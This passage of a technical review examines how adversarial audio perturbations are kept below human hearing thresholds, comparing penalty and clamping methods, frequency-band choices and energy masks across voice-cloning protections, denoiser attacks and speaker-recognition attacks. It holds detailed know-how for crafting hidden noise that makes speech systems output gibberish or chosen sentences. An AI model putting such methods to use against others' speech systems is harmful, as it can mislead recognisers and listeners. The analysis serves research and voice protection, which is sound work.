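The 100% success rate is weak evidence that the noise stayed within its limits. Whenever the attack fails, the program gives less weight to the penalty for noise above the threshold, so it puts the attack's success ahead of the limits. Qin and colleagues do not report how many bins ended above the threshold. An unweighted penalty of zero would mean that every bin stayed within its limit, but the method does not guarantee this.

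In *Voice Guard* (2023), Li, Ye and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to voice protection. Their perturbation disrupts voice conversion, in which a program makes one person's words sound as if another person had said them. They repeated the second stage with different values of α, using binary search to find the largest one at which the protection still worked, rather than adjusting α gradually. They counted the protection as working if the protected recording still passed automatic checks of quality, content and speaker identity, and the converted one failed at least one of them. By this criterion, it worked on 86% of recordings against one conversion system and 94% against another. The drawback was computing time, since the first stage took 3,000 steps and each round of the second took another 1,500.

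### Clamping the spectrum

A program can also enforce the limit directly, by cutting the noise back after every step. Schwarzer and colleagues do this in their attack on speech denoisers. Each step follows the gradient without regard to the threshold. The program then computes the perturbation's spectrum and multiplies every bin by

min(1, 10^((θ − Lδ) / 20))

A bin below the threshold keeps its value, because the factor is 1. A bin 6 dB over gets a factor of 0.5, which brings its amplitude down to the threshold. The phase, which is each wave's position in its cycle, does not change. This step is a projection, meaning that it moves a point back into a permitted region, and the whole procedure is projected gradient descent. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that their version may not find the nearest permitted perturbation.

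Unlike the penalty, a clamp puts staying within the limits ahead of making the attack succeed. The limits hold at every step, and the attack fails if no perturbation within them works. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried Lagrangian dual descent, a method related to Qin and colleagues' penalty, and report that it did not perform as well, though they give no figures.

The guarantee applies to the grid that the program edits, but may not hold exactly for the sound file. Because neighbouring frames overlap, two frames may imply different values for the same sample after the program changes them separately. The conversion back to sound has to combine these values, so a few bins in the finished file may be slightly above the threshold. Recomputing the grid from that file would find them.

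None of these methods can correct an error in the threshold. If the hearing model sets θ 5 dB too high in some bin, a clamp lets audible noise through and a penalty term is zero for it.

### A clamp for voice protection

*Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) uses a clamp to protect recordings from voice cloning. Cloning systems contain a speaker encoder, a network that summarises a voice as a list of numbers. Xu's program changes the recording until the encoder's output resembles that of a different real speaker, so the system clones the wrong voice.

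The clamp works on the spectrum of the protected recording instead of the perturbation alone. The program first compares the original speech with the masking threshold that the speech produces. In the strictest setting, it leaves bins unchanged where the speech is at or above the threshold and lets the other bins take any level up to the threshold. This setting therefore replaces only sound that listeners could not hear, and the replacement should also be inaudible.

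Xu's main experiments were less strict. They allowed every audible bin to move up or down by 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, but Xu does not specify the base. With the natural logarithm, an upward move can raise a bin's amplitude by 16%, which is like adding a component about 16 dB below the speech in that bin. With base 10, the increase can reach 41%, and the added component is less than 8 dB below the speech. For comparison, the earlier formulas put the threshold 8.4 dB below a tonal masker at 1,000 Hz. With either base, the tested recordings do not meet Xu's own definition of full masking.

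The test used 500 recordings from 100 speakers and four open-source cloning systems, at least three of them from 2023. Xu cloned each speaker's voice from the protected recordings and used three speaker recognisers to test whether the clones matched the real speaker. The table gives the results for one of them, ECAPA-TDNN, with Li and colleagues' program as the comparison. Each cell gives the figure for Silence-the-Mimic first, then Voice Guard.

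| Cloning system | Clones rejected | PESQ of the protected recording | Seconds per recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS | 95.4% / 95.2% | 2.54 / 1.72 | 1.0 / 30.9 |
| FreeVC | 98.8% / 84.4% | 2.86 / 1.79 | 2.0 / 56.8 |
| QuickVC | 99.6% / 97.8% | 2.59 / 1.73 | 1.8 / 79.7 |
| TriAAN-VC | 65.6% / 67.6% | 2.36 / 1.97 | 4.0 / 156.3 |

Silence-the-Mimic's largest gain in speed, a factor of 45, is on QuickVC, mostly because it needs only 80 steps. Xu also ran AntiFake, an older protection program that penalises poor sound quality, for 80 steps. Silence-the-Mimic was then only 1.6 times as fast on average, but its recordings had much higher PESQ scores on all four systems. A clamp lets the program stop early because it keeps the noise within limits from the first step.

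AntiFake also shows how strongly the results depend on the weight of a penalty. In a version that ran for 500 steps against FreeVC, doubling the weight cut the share of rejected clones from 78% to 55% and raised PESQ from 1.95 to 2.30. Multiplying the original weight by five cut the share to 3% and raised PESQ to 2.99. A clamp also has a setting, the tolerance for audible bins, but the user knows in advance how far it lets each bin move.

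Xu does not report how often the recognisers reject clones of unprotected speech, so some rejections may reflect poor cloning. This is unlikely to matter much for FreeVC, because a setting of AntiFake that barely protects led to rejection rates below 6%. Results also vary with the recogniser. For GPT-SoVITS, a different recogniser rejected 69% of the clones from Silence-the-Mimic's recordings and 81% from Voice Guard's. Xu also computed perturbations on other models and tested them on the commercial service ElevenLabs. The recognisers rejected an average of 71.5% of the clones, compared with 81.8% for AntiFake, but AntiFake's recordings had a PESQ of only 1.22, against 2.47 for Xu's.

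The paper's evidence does not establish its title's claim that the perturbations are imperceptible. All the quality figures come from programs that predict listeners' ratings, and PESQ scores between 2.4 and 2.9 are well short of the maximum of 4.5. Keeping the noise within the limit for each bin is also not enough for good quality. For two of the systems, Xu added a loss term that penalizes abrupt changes in the noise over time. Without this term, the predicted rating of recordings protected against FreeVC fell from 3.80 to 2.74 on a five-point scale, although the clamp was the same.

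### Hidden noise against speech denoisers

Schwarzer and colleagues give the most detailed account of a clamp in the March 2026 revision of their study. Speech denoisers remove background noise in video calls and may eventually do so in hearing aids. An adversarial perturbation is also added noise, so one might expect denoisers to remove it.

The study covers four open-source denoisers published between 2020 and 2023. The attack is white-box and tries to make the denoiser's output unintelligible. Its loss uses STOI, which compares a recording with the clean speech to predict how much of it people would understand. A score of 1 means the two match, and scores around zero or below mean little speech is left. Schwarzer and colleagues rejected the more common squared error between the two waveforms because attacks could raise it by making the denoiser leave the background noise in, without making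 the speech unintelligible.

The threshold combined simultaneous and temporal masking. Listeners in earlier studies had noticed perturbations that stayed within the unaltered threshold, so Schwarzer and colleagues lowered it by 12 dB in every bin. This masking offset allows for errors in the hearing model, which, for example, doesn't account for how noise adds up across a critical band. The bins in this study are about 31 Hz apart. If the noise were exactly at the threshold in every bin, its combined power in a critical band would be about 5 dB above the threshold for a single tone at 1,000 Hz, and about 13 dB above it at 5,000 Hz. A 12 dB offset is therefore more than enough at 1,000 Hz but about 1 dB too small at 5,000 Hz.

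The next table shows the change in STOI from the denoiser's input to its output, before and after the attack. The figures are averages over 20 recordings with some reverberation and with background noise 30 dB below the speech, after 5,000 steps for each denoiser.

| Denoiser | Parameters (millions) | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-SubNet+ | 8.7 | +0.04 | −0.34 |
| FRCRN | 10.3 | +0.06 | −1.03 |
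| Demucs | 33.5 | +0.03 | −1.08 |
| MP-SENet | 2.3 | +0.04 | −1.26 |

The attack made three of the four denoisers produce gibberish, and people who tried to transcribe the output got almost no words right. Without the attack, each denoiser made the speech slightly easier to understand. The attack worked even on nearly clean recordings, with background noise 70 dB below the speech, where little besides the speech itself can mask the perturbation.

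Full-SubNet+ resisted the attack better because its gradients often grew to 10³⁰ or more, too large for the computer to use reliably. This is weak protection, because an attacker may find a way around the faulty gradients or use a method that does not need them. The number of parameters does not explain the differences between networks, as the largest and smallest both failed badly.

Other goals were harder to reach within the same limits. Schwarzer and colleagues tried to make the denoisers output a chosen sentence. Some of these attempts counted as successes by their STOI scores, but a listener could make out only a faint, robotic trace of the sentence. A single perturbation for many recordings did little damage, because in every bin it has to stay below the lowest of the recordings' thresholds. Perturbations made for one denoiser had almost no effect on the other three.

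Schwarzer and colleagues varied the safety margin by repeating the attacks with offsets of −8 and −16 dB. At −16 dB, they also made forward masking fade twice as fast. The attacks did substantial damage at every setting, though tighter limits weakened them, most of all when there was no reverberation and little background noise. The researchers heard crackling in a sample recording at −8 dB, which disappeared as they tightened the limits.

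### Comparing five constraints

Schwarzer and colleagues then compared five ways of limiting the noise, using one recording and one denoiser, Demucs. All five used the same optimiser and ran for 5,000 steps. Their full method lowered STOI by about 1.1. For three of the others, they searched for the tightest setting that lowered STOI at least as much. The fifth used Qin and colleagues' threshold without an offset, enforced here with a clamp instead of a penalty.

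| Limit on the noise | Masking offset | Change in STOI |
|---|---|---|
| Same maximum in every bin | none | −1.1 or slightly more |
| Total energy over all bins | none | −1.1 or slightly more |
| Simultaneous masking only | −8.4 dB | −1.1 or slightly more |
| Simultaneous masking only, as in Qin and colleagues | 0 dB | −1.4 |
| Simultaneous and temporal masking (full method) | −12 dB | −1.1 |

Without temporal masking, the offset had to rise from −12 to −8.4 dB for the attack to do the same damage. Temporal masking therefore helped the attack as much as raising the threshold by 3.6 dB in every bin, a factor of about 1.5 in amplitude.

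The simpler method allows 3.6 dB more noise than the full method except just before and after loud sounds, where temporal masking raises the threshold and the full method may allow more. The simpler method's extra noise may be easier to hear in pauses and steady sounds. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a single recording. The search also kept the tightest sufficient setting it tried, so a finer search might have found a slightly smaller gap.

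The 3.6 dB figure does not measure what people hear, and Schwarzer and colleagues did not run a listening test on this comparison. They did publish audio samples of the five versions, and they describe the one with Qin and colleagues' threshold as having the most audible noise. The full method has the advantage only if listeners do not hear the extra noise around loud sounds. That is plausible for noise that follows a loud sound but doubtful for noise that precedes it, because backward masking is unreliable.

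## Why high-frequency noise is hard to hide

Some methods don't use a full masking threshold. Instead, they put most of the noise in a frequency band where listeners are expected to miss it, but the band differs between methods.

*HASP* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) protects speech on a phone from unwanted transcription and is designed to keep the noise out of the range from 200 to 5,000 Hz. *VSMask* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) protects live speech from voice cloning and allows stronger noise below 1,600 Hz and above 4,000 Hz than in between. Both groups of researchers put some of the noise at high frequencies because they reason that the ear is less sensitive outside the middle range. *IO-RAE* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead weakens high-frequency noise because it sounds harsh. *EveGuard* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps its added noise below 500 Hz.

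Much of the disagreement about whether high-frequency noise is hard to hide comes from the word "high", which can mean 6,000 Hz, where the ear hears well, or 16,000 Hz, where it hears badly. The rest arises because speech does not always have energy near the noise's frequency to mask it.

### The ear is still sensitive at 8,000 Hz

The formula for the threshold in quiet, used earlier to compute the masking threshold, gives these values:

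| Frequency | Threshold in quiet (dB SPL) | Present in a 16 kHz recording |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 23.0 | yes |
| 1,000 Hz | 3.4 | yes |
| 3,300 Hz | −5.0 | yes |
| 8,000 Hz | 4.8 | upper limit |
| 12,000 Hz | 21.2 | no |
| 16,000 Hz | 65.9 | no |

Between 1,000 and 8,000 Hz, the threshold stays within a range of 10 dB. It then rises by 16 dB up to 12,000 Hz and by another 45 dB up to 16,000 Hz. Speech sampled at 16 kHz ends just before this steep rise, so its "high frequencies" are ones that a young listener hears about as well as 1,000 Hz. The insensitive part of such a recording is the bass, where a 100 Hz tone has to be 18 dB stronger than one at 8,000 Hz to be heard. (The formula is a smooth fit, and measured averages differ from it by several decibels at some frequencies, including 8,000 Hz.)

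A recording sampled at 48 kHz contains frequencies up to 24,000 Hz, including a band that most adults barely hear. Noise in that band can go unnoticed at levels that would be obvious at 6,000 Hz, but it only works against a model that uses those frequencies. A recogniser that takes 16 kHz audio discards everything above 8,000 Hz, including this noise, before recognition begins.

### Vowels hide almost nothing above 4,000 Hz

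During speech, the masking threshold can rise far above the threshold in quiet, but only near frequencies where the speech is strong.

The earlier worked example had a single masker of 70 dB at 1,000 Hz. Adding a 50 dB component at 3,000 Hz makes it more like a vowel. By the same formulas, which include the upward spread of masking, the first masker raises the threshold only at frequencies up to about 1,800 Hz, and the second only up to about 4,100 Hz. The limit at 6,000 Hz is therefore the threshold in quiet, 2.1 dB, compared with 61.6 dB at 1,000 Hz.

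An attacker might add noise 31 dB weaker than this frame, the average in Carlini and Wagner's attack, with its power spread evenly from 0 to 8,000 Hz. The ear's filter around 1,000 Hz is about 132 Hz wide and collects about 21 dB of noise, which is 40 dB below the masking threshold. The filter around 6,000 Hz is about 670 Hz wide by Moore's equation and collects about 28 dB, which is 26 dB above the threshold there. The listener hears a hiss over the vowel, although the noise as a whole is much weaker than the speech.

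Auditory filters are wider at high frequencies, which makes noise there even harder to hide. The filter at 6,000 Hz is five times as wide as the one at 1,000 Hz, so noise with equal power per hertz delivers about 7 dB more to it. A perturbation must therefore have less power per hertz at high frequencies just to be equally strong at the output of each filter.

Unlike the vowel, an "s" masks noise better at high frequencies than at low ones. If the hiss supplies a 50 dB masker at 6,000 Hz, the formula for tonal maskers gives a limit of 38.6 dB for noise at that frequency, over 36 dB higher than during the vowel. The formula for noise-like maskers, which suits an "s" better, gives 44.5 dB. At 1,000 Hz, where this simplified "s" has no energy, the limit falls to 3.4 dB.

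Speech can mask some high-frequency noise even during vowels, because most vowels have some weak energy above 4,000 Hz and forward masking from an "s" covers the start of the following vowel. But an "s" lasts only about a tenth of a second, and a steady high-frequency perturbation continues through all the vowels and pauses around it.

*Perceptible or Not?* (2026), a study of how to trace fake speech to the system that generated it, uses test noise that follows this pattern. The noise lies above 6,000 Hz, and its energy is proportional to the speech's energy in that band at each moment, so it grows during an "s" and shrinks during a vowel. The researchers chose this band for a different reason, which is that such high frequencies contribute little to recognising words.

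### Why attacks put noise there anyway

An attack that limits only the size of its perturbation has good reasons to use high frequencies. Many speech recognisers begin by boosting them, because speech is weak there. This step is called pre-emphasis. In the version that Xu and colleagues describe, the recogniser replaces each sample x[n] with

x[n] − 0.97 x[n−1]

Low-frequency sound changes little from one sample to the next, so the subtraction in pre-emphasis nearly cancels it. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, pre-emphasis weakens a 100 Hz tone by 26 dB and strengthens an 8,000 Hz tone by 6 dB. Two such tones of equal amplitude therefore reach the next stage 32 dB apart. A cap on sample values allows both tones the same amplitude, so a program searching for the most effective noise under that cap will tend to favour the higher one. The gradient also steers the search toward high frequencies,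 because it passes back through the same filter.

Recognisers also commonly take the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band. The logarithm reflects relative changes, so weak noise can greatly change an almost empty band. Noise of 30 dB raises the level of a band containing 20 dB of speech by more than 10 dB, but it raises the level of a band containing 60 dB of speech by only a few thousandths of a decibel.

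When a frequency band contains almost no speech, added noise has little to compete with, either in the recogniser's features or in the ear. This makes the band attractive for changing the recogniser's output but poor for hiding noise. It probably explains part of the hiss produced by attacks that don't use a hearing model, although the strength of the hiss will depend on how each recogniser prepares the audio.

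### Moving noise out of the sensitive range

HASP computes its noise from MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients), a compact set of numbers that summarises the spectrum of each frame. Many recognisers at the time used MFCCs as input, so noise that disturbs them can affect several recognisers at once. The program computes how each sample affects these numbers and pushes the numbers towards zero, without aiming at a particular wrong sentence.

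The first of the two rules that shape the noise steers it away from 200 to 5,000 Hz, which Xu and colleagues describe as the sensitive range, where people hear sounds below 30 dB. By the formula behind the table, however, the threshold in quiet stays below 30 dB from about 70 Hz to about 13,000 Hz, and at 5,000 Hz it is only 0.5 dB. In a 16 kHz recording, the rule sensibly moves some noise into the quiet bass region below 200 Hz, but it also moves noise into the region from 5,000 to 8,000 Hz, which is a poor place for it because people can still hear faint sounds there.

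The second rule makes up for the reduced range by concentrating noise around the loudest 10% or so of the frequency components. In a vowel, most of these lie inside the range that the first rule is meant to clear, so the two rules conflict. Masking gives more support to the second rule, which puts noise near the speech components that can cover it.

Xu and colleagues claim that the two rules together reduce the noise people can perceive by 42%, but they do not explain how they measured this or report a listening test. They also give an average word error rate of about 84.5% for DeepSpeech's transcriptions. The accompanying description suggests that this figure is for the basic method, without the two rules, so it does not measure how much protection the quieter version keeps.

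VSMask has better evidence for its choice of bands. It protects speech while a person is still talking, so it cannot compute a masking threshold for the whole recording. Its neural network takes 1.25 seconds of speech and predicts noise for a short stretch that has not yet arrived. Wang and colleagues first tried putting all the noise at low frequencies, but this did not protect the voice well enough, so they used noise at all frequencies with a different cap in each band.

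They took the bands from equal-loudness contours, which give the level a tone at each frequency needs to sound as loud as a reference tone. They raised the noise cap to 1.15 times its original value below 1,600 Hz, lowered it to 0.85 times between 1,600 and 4,000 Hz, and left it unchanged above 4,000 Hz. If these caps apply to ordinary amplitudes, the highest and lowest are only 2.6 dB apart. The threshold in quiet differs by 28 dB between 100 and 3,300 Hz, so the weighting is a mild correction.

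Wang and colleagues tested the weights by asking 25 volunteers to compare original recordings with protected ones. They had chosen weights that did not change how well the protection worked. With the weights, volunteers described the noise as negligible or inaudible in over 60% of answers, and as noticeable but tolerable in about 30%. Without them, volunteers described it as negligible or inaudible in fewer than half of the answers, and as conspicuous in more than 20%.

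Weaker noise in the middle band may well explain the improvement, but the test does not isolate its effect, because the low-frequency cap changed at the same time. The high-frequency cap did not change, so the result does not directly support putting noise above 4,000 Hz. The sample rate of the recordings may also matter. Wang and colleagues say that the two cloning systems in their listening test use 48 kHz audio, in which the band above 4,000 Hz extends to 24,000 Hz and includes frequencies that people cannot hear. In 16 kHz audio, the band ends at 8,000 Hz and includes no inaudible frequencies.

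Equal-loudness contours and the threshold in quiet are both measured with sounds heard alone, so neither shows where a particular syllable will mask noise. During a pause, noise is easiest to hear in the middle band, but a vowel with a strong resonance at 2,500 Hz may mask it well there.

### Low and middle frequencies

EveGuard uses low frequencies mainly because the sensors it is meant to defeat respond best to them. Radar, laser-based sensors and a phone's accelerometer can pick up the vibrations of a loudspeaker, or of objects near it, and an eavesdropper can reconstruct speech from those vibrations. In measurements by Chang and colleagues, the radar's signal was close to its noise floor above 2,000 Hz. The phone's accelerometer took 500 readings a second, so it captured nothing above 250 Hz.

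Noise below 500 Hz makes up a large share of what the eavesdropper's vibration sensor picks up, but a smaller share of what a person hears. A recogniser using an ordinary microphone receives the whole spectrum, so the success of low-frequency noise against vibration sensors does not mean it will work there. Wang and colleagues' failed attempt with low frequencies alone suggests that voice cloning systems are also harder to mislead this way.

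Chang and colleagues also tested how much low-frequency noise people can tolerate. They asked 24 participants to write down sentences with added white noise, limited to frequencies below either 500 Hz or 1,000 Hz. The noise below 500 Hz did not affect understanding at an SNR above 6 dB. With the noise below 1,000 Hz, participants needed an SNR of more than 16 dB to understand the sentences accurately, so the noise had to be 10 dB weaker. One likely reason is that the wider band covers more of the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another.

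The test measured understanding, so noise that passed it could still have been plainly audible. It compared two bands that both start at the bottom of the spectrum and included no high-frequency noise. It supports choosing 500 Hz over 1,000 Hz as an upper limit but provides no direct evidence about 6,000 Hz.

For the finished system, Chang and colleagues set the low-frequency noise at an SNR of 16 dB, well above the 6 dB needed to understand the speech, and added a filter that slightly changes the spectrum of the speech itself. In a separate survey, 24 volunteers who did not know about the changes rated the naturalness of the modified speech at 4.59 out of 5, compared with 4.69 for the original recordings. This is a good result for quality, but the survey did not measure whether people could tell the two apart.

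Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, added noise that made two speech translation systems, Seamless and Canary, output chosen sentences such as "Are you insane?". In every round of the search for this noise, they used a band-pass filter to remove frequencies below 1,000 Hz and above 4,000 Hz. They did this to make the noise harder to notice and to help the attack work in languages that the search did not include.

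This band contains the frequencies where the threshold in quiet is lowest, including most of the range that VSMask weakens, so it is the worst choice during a pause. During a vowel, it contains some of the resonances, which can mask noise close to them, and it avoids the uncovered region above 4,000 Hz. Liu and colleagues therefore rely more on the speech to cover the noise, while Wang and colleagues rely more on the ear's lower sensitivity. When a loudspeaker plays its noise into a room, VSMask itself removes the outer bands with a band-pass filter that keeps only 500 to 4,000 Hz.

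Other methods hardly restrict the frequencies of their noise. *MUTE* (2026), a voice-protection method, confines its noise to what it calls the primary speech band, from 80 to 7,600 Hz, which is almost the full frequency range of a recording sampled at 16 kHz. The stated reason is robustness, because filtering and denoising tend to remove low-energy perturbations. A band this wide does little to keep noise out of the higher frequencies that a vowel leaves unmasked.

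### A running total as a filter

IO-RAE changes the balance between low and high frequencies by using the running total of its perturbation's samples as the noise. Zhu and colleagues call this a Cumulative Signal Attack.

If δ[n] is the perturbation at sample n and c[n] is the running total, then

c[n] = c[n−1] + δ[n]

so that

δ[n] = c[n] − c[n−1]

For a steady wave of one frequency, going back one sample is the same as turning the wave back by a fixed angle. That angle is w = 2πf/fₛ radians, where f is the frequency and fₛ the sampling rate. In the notation of Fourier transforms, the turn is a multiplication by e^(−jw), where j is the square root of −1. If Δ and C are the spectra of the perturbation and of its running total,

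Δ(w) = C(w) × (1 − e^(−jw))

The gain of the running total is the size of C divided by the size of Δ:

1 / |1 − e^(−jw)| = 1 / √(2 − 2 cos w) = 1 / (2 sin(w/2))

At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, this gives the values in the second column. The third shows the pre-emphasis filter described earlier.

| Frequency | Running total | Pre-emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | +28.1 dB | −26.2 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | +8.2 dB | −8.3 dB |
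| 2,667 Hz | 0 dB | −0.1 dB |
| 4,000 Hz | −3.0 dB | +2.9 dB |
| 8,000 Hz | −6.0 dB | +5.9 dB |

The running total mainly strengthens the bass. It boosts all frequencies below 2,667 Hz, a sixth of the sampling rate, and weakens none by more than 6 dB. Zhu and colleagues describe it as suppressing high frequencies, which is right only in relation to the low ones. It lowers the noise at 8,000 Hz by 34 dB relative to the noise at 100 Hz.

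The two filters in the table almost cancel. If a recogniser uses pre-emphasis, it boosts high frequencies, so the search favours them. The running total then tilts the noise back towards low frequencies by nearly the same amount. This may explain how the method can reduce the hiss without losing its effect on the recogniser, although Zhu and colleagues do not offer this explanation.

They derive the same gain as an approximation for long recordings, but it is exact at any length when the perturbation's samples add up to zero. Otherwise, their running total ends at a nonzero value, which adds an error that a longer recording may not remove.

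To save storage, the program gives each pair of neighbouring samples the same perturbation value, which also reduces noise at the top of the spectrum. Relative to its level at low frequencies, the spectrum is multiplied by cos(w/2). This lowers the noise by 3 dB at 4,000 Hz and 8 dB at 6,000 Hz, and removes it completely at 8,000 Hz. Between 6,000 and 8,000 Hz, the repetition weakens the noise more than the running total does.

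### Noise that replaces a word

IO-RAE aims to hide the key words of a recording from both machines and people, while letting authorised listeners restore them. One program picks the key words and another finds when each occurs. A language model generates replacements that fit the sentence. The system then makes each key word quieter and adds noise that leads the speech recogniser to output the replacement. It also stores in the audio file the information needed to undo the change.

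When the system adds noise during these words, it also makes the speech much quieter, which removes most of the masker. It divides the speech's amplitude by a factor that depends on how loud the recording is. The factor is 5 for a peak at a tenth of the maximum level and rises to at most 30, so each word loses between 14 and 29.5 dB. Wherever masking sets the limit, the masking threshold falls by at least as much.

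Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 200 recordings from each of three collections, with a version of DeepSpeech as the target. In the table, STOI is the predicted intelligibility of the altered recording.

| Recordings | SNR | PESQ | STOI | Recogniser output the chosen sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 3.3 dB | 3.02 | 0.89 | 96.5% |
| Common Voice | 1.8 dB | 2.60 | 0.83 | 96.5% |
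| TIMIT | −12.4 dB | 2.41 | 0.78 | 95.0% |

Szurley and Kolter's masking-aware attack had an SNR of 24.1 dB, about 21 dB better than the best figure here. The two are not quite comparable, because IO-RAE's SNR presumably counts all differences from the original, including the speech the system removed. Some of the low SNR on LibriSpeech may come from the quieter words.

Removing speech cannot explain the figure for TIMIT, because it can at worst leave a difference as strong as the speech itself, an SNR of 0 dB. At −12.4 dB, the difference has about 17 times the power of the original speech, so the system must have added noise far stronger than the speech.

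Some of that noise may be inaudible. The running total has a gain of 48 dB at 10 Hz, and the gain keeps growing towards zero frequency. A large part of the added power may therefore lie below 50 Hz, where the threshold in quiet is high and many loudspeakers produce little sound. This would fit the quality scores, which are poor but not as poor as one would expect from audible noise with 17 times the power of the speech. The scores also cover the whole recording, including words that the system did not change, which could raise them.

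Zhu and colleagues claim that the running total makes the noise less harsh, not that people will fail to notice it. They consider the demand for imperceptible noise a weakness of earlier reversible methods, because a listener could still make out the private content. As evidence that their noise is less harsh, they show that it has much less energy at middle and high frequencies than ordinary adversarial noise. The derivation predicts this difference, which makes a softer sound plausible, but the main text reports no listening test of harshness or of whether people notice the noise.

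It also gives no results for recordings in which the system only makes the key words quieter. IO-RAE stopped the recogniser from transcribing the key words correctly in all or nearly all of the recordings, but the missing speech may explain some of this success. The chosen replacements are better evidence that the noise works, because just making a word quieter would rarely lead a recogniser to output one particular alternative.

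The running total applies the same gains to every sound in a word. During a vowel, this moves noise away from the high frequencies, where it is exposed, and towards the frequencies where the speech is stronger. During an "s", it weakens the noise at the frequencies where the consonant could mask it and strengthens it in the bass, where the consonant has almost no energy.

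## Energy-adaptive embedding

Energy-adaptive embedding avoids most of the computation needed for a masking threshold. The speech energy in a time-frequency bin, or in a small group of bins, determines whether noise goes there and how strong it may be, with noise going into high-energy bins and little or none into low-energy ones.

This rule matches the masking threshold best at spectral peaks. By the formulas used earlier, the threshold at a tonal masker's own frequency is 6 to 12 dB below the masker, whatever the masker's level, so if the speech there becomes 10 dB stronger, the noise can too. Noise kept 15 dB below the speech in its own bin therefore stays below the threshold at each masker's own frequency, and it also fades during pauses.

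Using energy instead of a masking threshold saves little computing time, because programs such as Xu's compute the threshold only once, whereas every step of the search runs a neural network and computes its gradient. A better reason to use energy is that the rule only compares parts of the recording with each other, so it needs no guess about playback volume. For the same reason, it cannot account for the threshold in quiet.

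### Masked energy perturbation

Park and Kim (2026), in *An Effective Energy Mask-Based Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition*, use the local energy as a switch. Their method, masked energy perturbation (MEP), protects a voice by making speaker recognisers fail to identify it. The program cuts the recording into 25 ms frames that start 12.5 ms apart and computes the energy of each bin,

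x(m, k) = |S(m, k)|²

where S(m, k) is the Fourier coefficient of frame m in bin k. It then discards the top 5% of all the energies in the recording and takes the highest remaining value as the reference. This prevents a single loud click from setting the reference. The cut-off is 20 dB below the reference, or a hundredth of its energy. The energy mask μ(m, k) is 1 for bins at or above the cut-off and 0 for the rest.

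The attack passes the energies through a mel filterbank, a set of overlapping filters that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, and takes logarithms. From these values the speaker recogniser computes its numerical summary of the voice, called an embedding. The gradient of the loss shows which way each bin's energy should move to change the embedding. The program keeps only the sign of the gradient and multiplies it by the mask:

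δ ← δ + α × sign(∇ℓ) × μ

Each step moves the energy of every open bin up or down by the same amount, α, and leaves the closed bins unchanged. The basic version takes one step, and the iterative version, I-MEP, takes 20. I-MEP also caps the total change at ε = 0.0002, but this cap has no effect because α is ε/20. Finally, the program takes square roots of the energies to get amplitudes and converts them back to sound, presumably with the original phases.

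The mask comes from a method for training speech recognisers. In *Small energy masking for improved neural network training for end-to-end speech recognition*, Kim, Kim and Indurthi (2020) blanked out the bins of the training recordings that fell below a cut-off, chosen at random each time between 80 dB below the reference and the reference itself. The word error rate fell from 4.19% to 3.72% on clear LibriSpeech recordings and from 13.47% to 11.65% on harder ones. Fixed cut-offs from −80 to −50 dB did not help. Kim and colleagues judged the method by how well the recogniser learned, so their results are not evidence of what people hear.

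Park and Kim set the cut-off at −20 dB, which they call suitable for their attack, but they report no results for other values. Kim and colleagues found that, in a sample of 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, an average of 74.3% of bins lay more than 20 dB below the reference. The share is probably higher in Park and Kim's version, because half of their evenly spaced bins lie above 4,000 Hz, where speech is usually weak, compared with only about a quarter of the mel scale up to 8,000 Hz.

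### Where the noise goes, and how much

Park and Kim contradict themselves about which bins receive the noise. In the abstract, they describe masking the small-energy regions and "targeting areas less noticeable to the human auditory model". In the conclusion, they write that the method targets low-energy regions, but in the introduction they write that it distorts high-energy components. The equations and the algorithm confirm the introduction's description, because they multiply the noise by a mask that is zero in weak bins.

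The confusion may come from the word "masking", which here means blanking out part of the data, not one sound hiding another. Noise added to the weak bins would be poorly hidden because those bins contain little speech to cover it.

Park and Kim are also inconsistent about how strong the noise should be. One of their equations multiplies the perturbation by the speech's energy, so the noise grows and shrinks with it. Their algorithm leaves this factor out and only switches the noise on or off.

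With the equation, a bin's energy P changes by a fixed percentage. A change of 5%, for example, alters the amplitude by about 2.5%, which puts the noise 32 dB below the speech in every open bin. With the algorithm, every open bin's energy changes by the same amount δ, and its amplitude changes by

√(P + δ) − √P ≈ δ / (2√P)

The approximation holds when δ is small compared with P. The noise amplitude is then inversely proportional to the speech amplitude, which is the opposite of what masking requires. A bin at the cut-off, 20 dB below the reference, receives noise about 20 dB stronger than a bin at the reference does, so its noise-to-speech ratio is about 40 dB higher.

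The results suggest that Park and Kim ran the algorithm rather than the equation. With their ε of 0.0002 as the multiplier, the equation would change each bin's energy by at most 0.02% and put the noise about 80 dB below the speech. Even 20 full-size changes in the same direction would leave it 54 dB below, but they report SNRs between 34 and 38 dB.

### Quality and error rates

Park and Kim tested MEP on recordings from 116 LibriSpeech speakers, with an average of 113 recordings each. They made white-box attacks on three speaker recognisers. For comparison, they ran four standard attacks without an energy mask. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the full permitted amount in one step. I-FGSM takes several smaller steps instead, and MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes small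 steps but usually starts from a random perturbation.

They measured the effect on the recognisers by the equal error rate. A speaker recogniser gives each pair of recordings a similarity score and accepts them as the same speaker if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes it reject more genuine pairs, while lowering it makes it accept more impostors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine pairs rejected equals the share of impostor pairs accepted. It is 0% for a perfect recogniser and 50% for one that guesses at random.

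In the table, PESQ and SNR are averages over the three recognisers, which barely differed on either measure.

| Attack | PESQ | SNR (dB) | Equal error rate, ResNetSE34-L | ResNetSE34-V | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.25% | 0.01% | 6.38% |
| FGSM | 2.61 | 27.6 | 41.67% | 41.67% | 43.16% |
| I-FGSM | 3.27 | 33.8 | 42.12% | 42.29% | 42.36% |
| MI-FGSM | 3.69 | 34.9 | 42.78% | 40.40% | 42.29% |
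| PGD | 2.84 | 29.9 | 43.48% | 40.06% | 41.66% |
| MEP | 3.68 | 33.9 | 42.62% | 42.62% | 43.37% |
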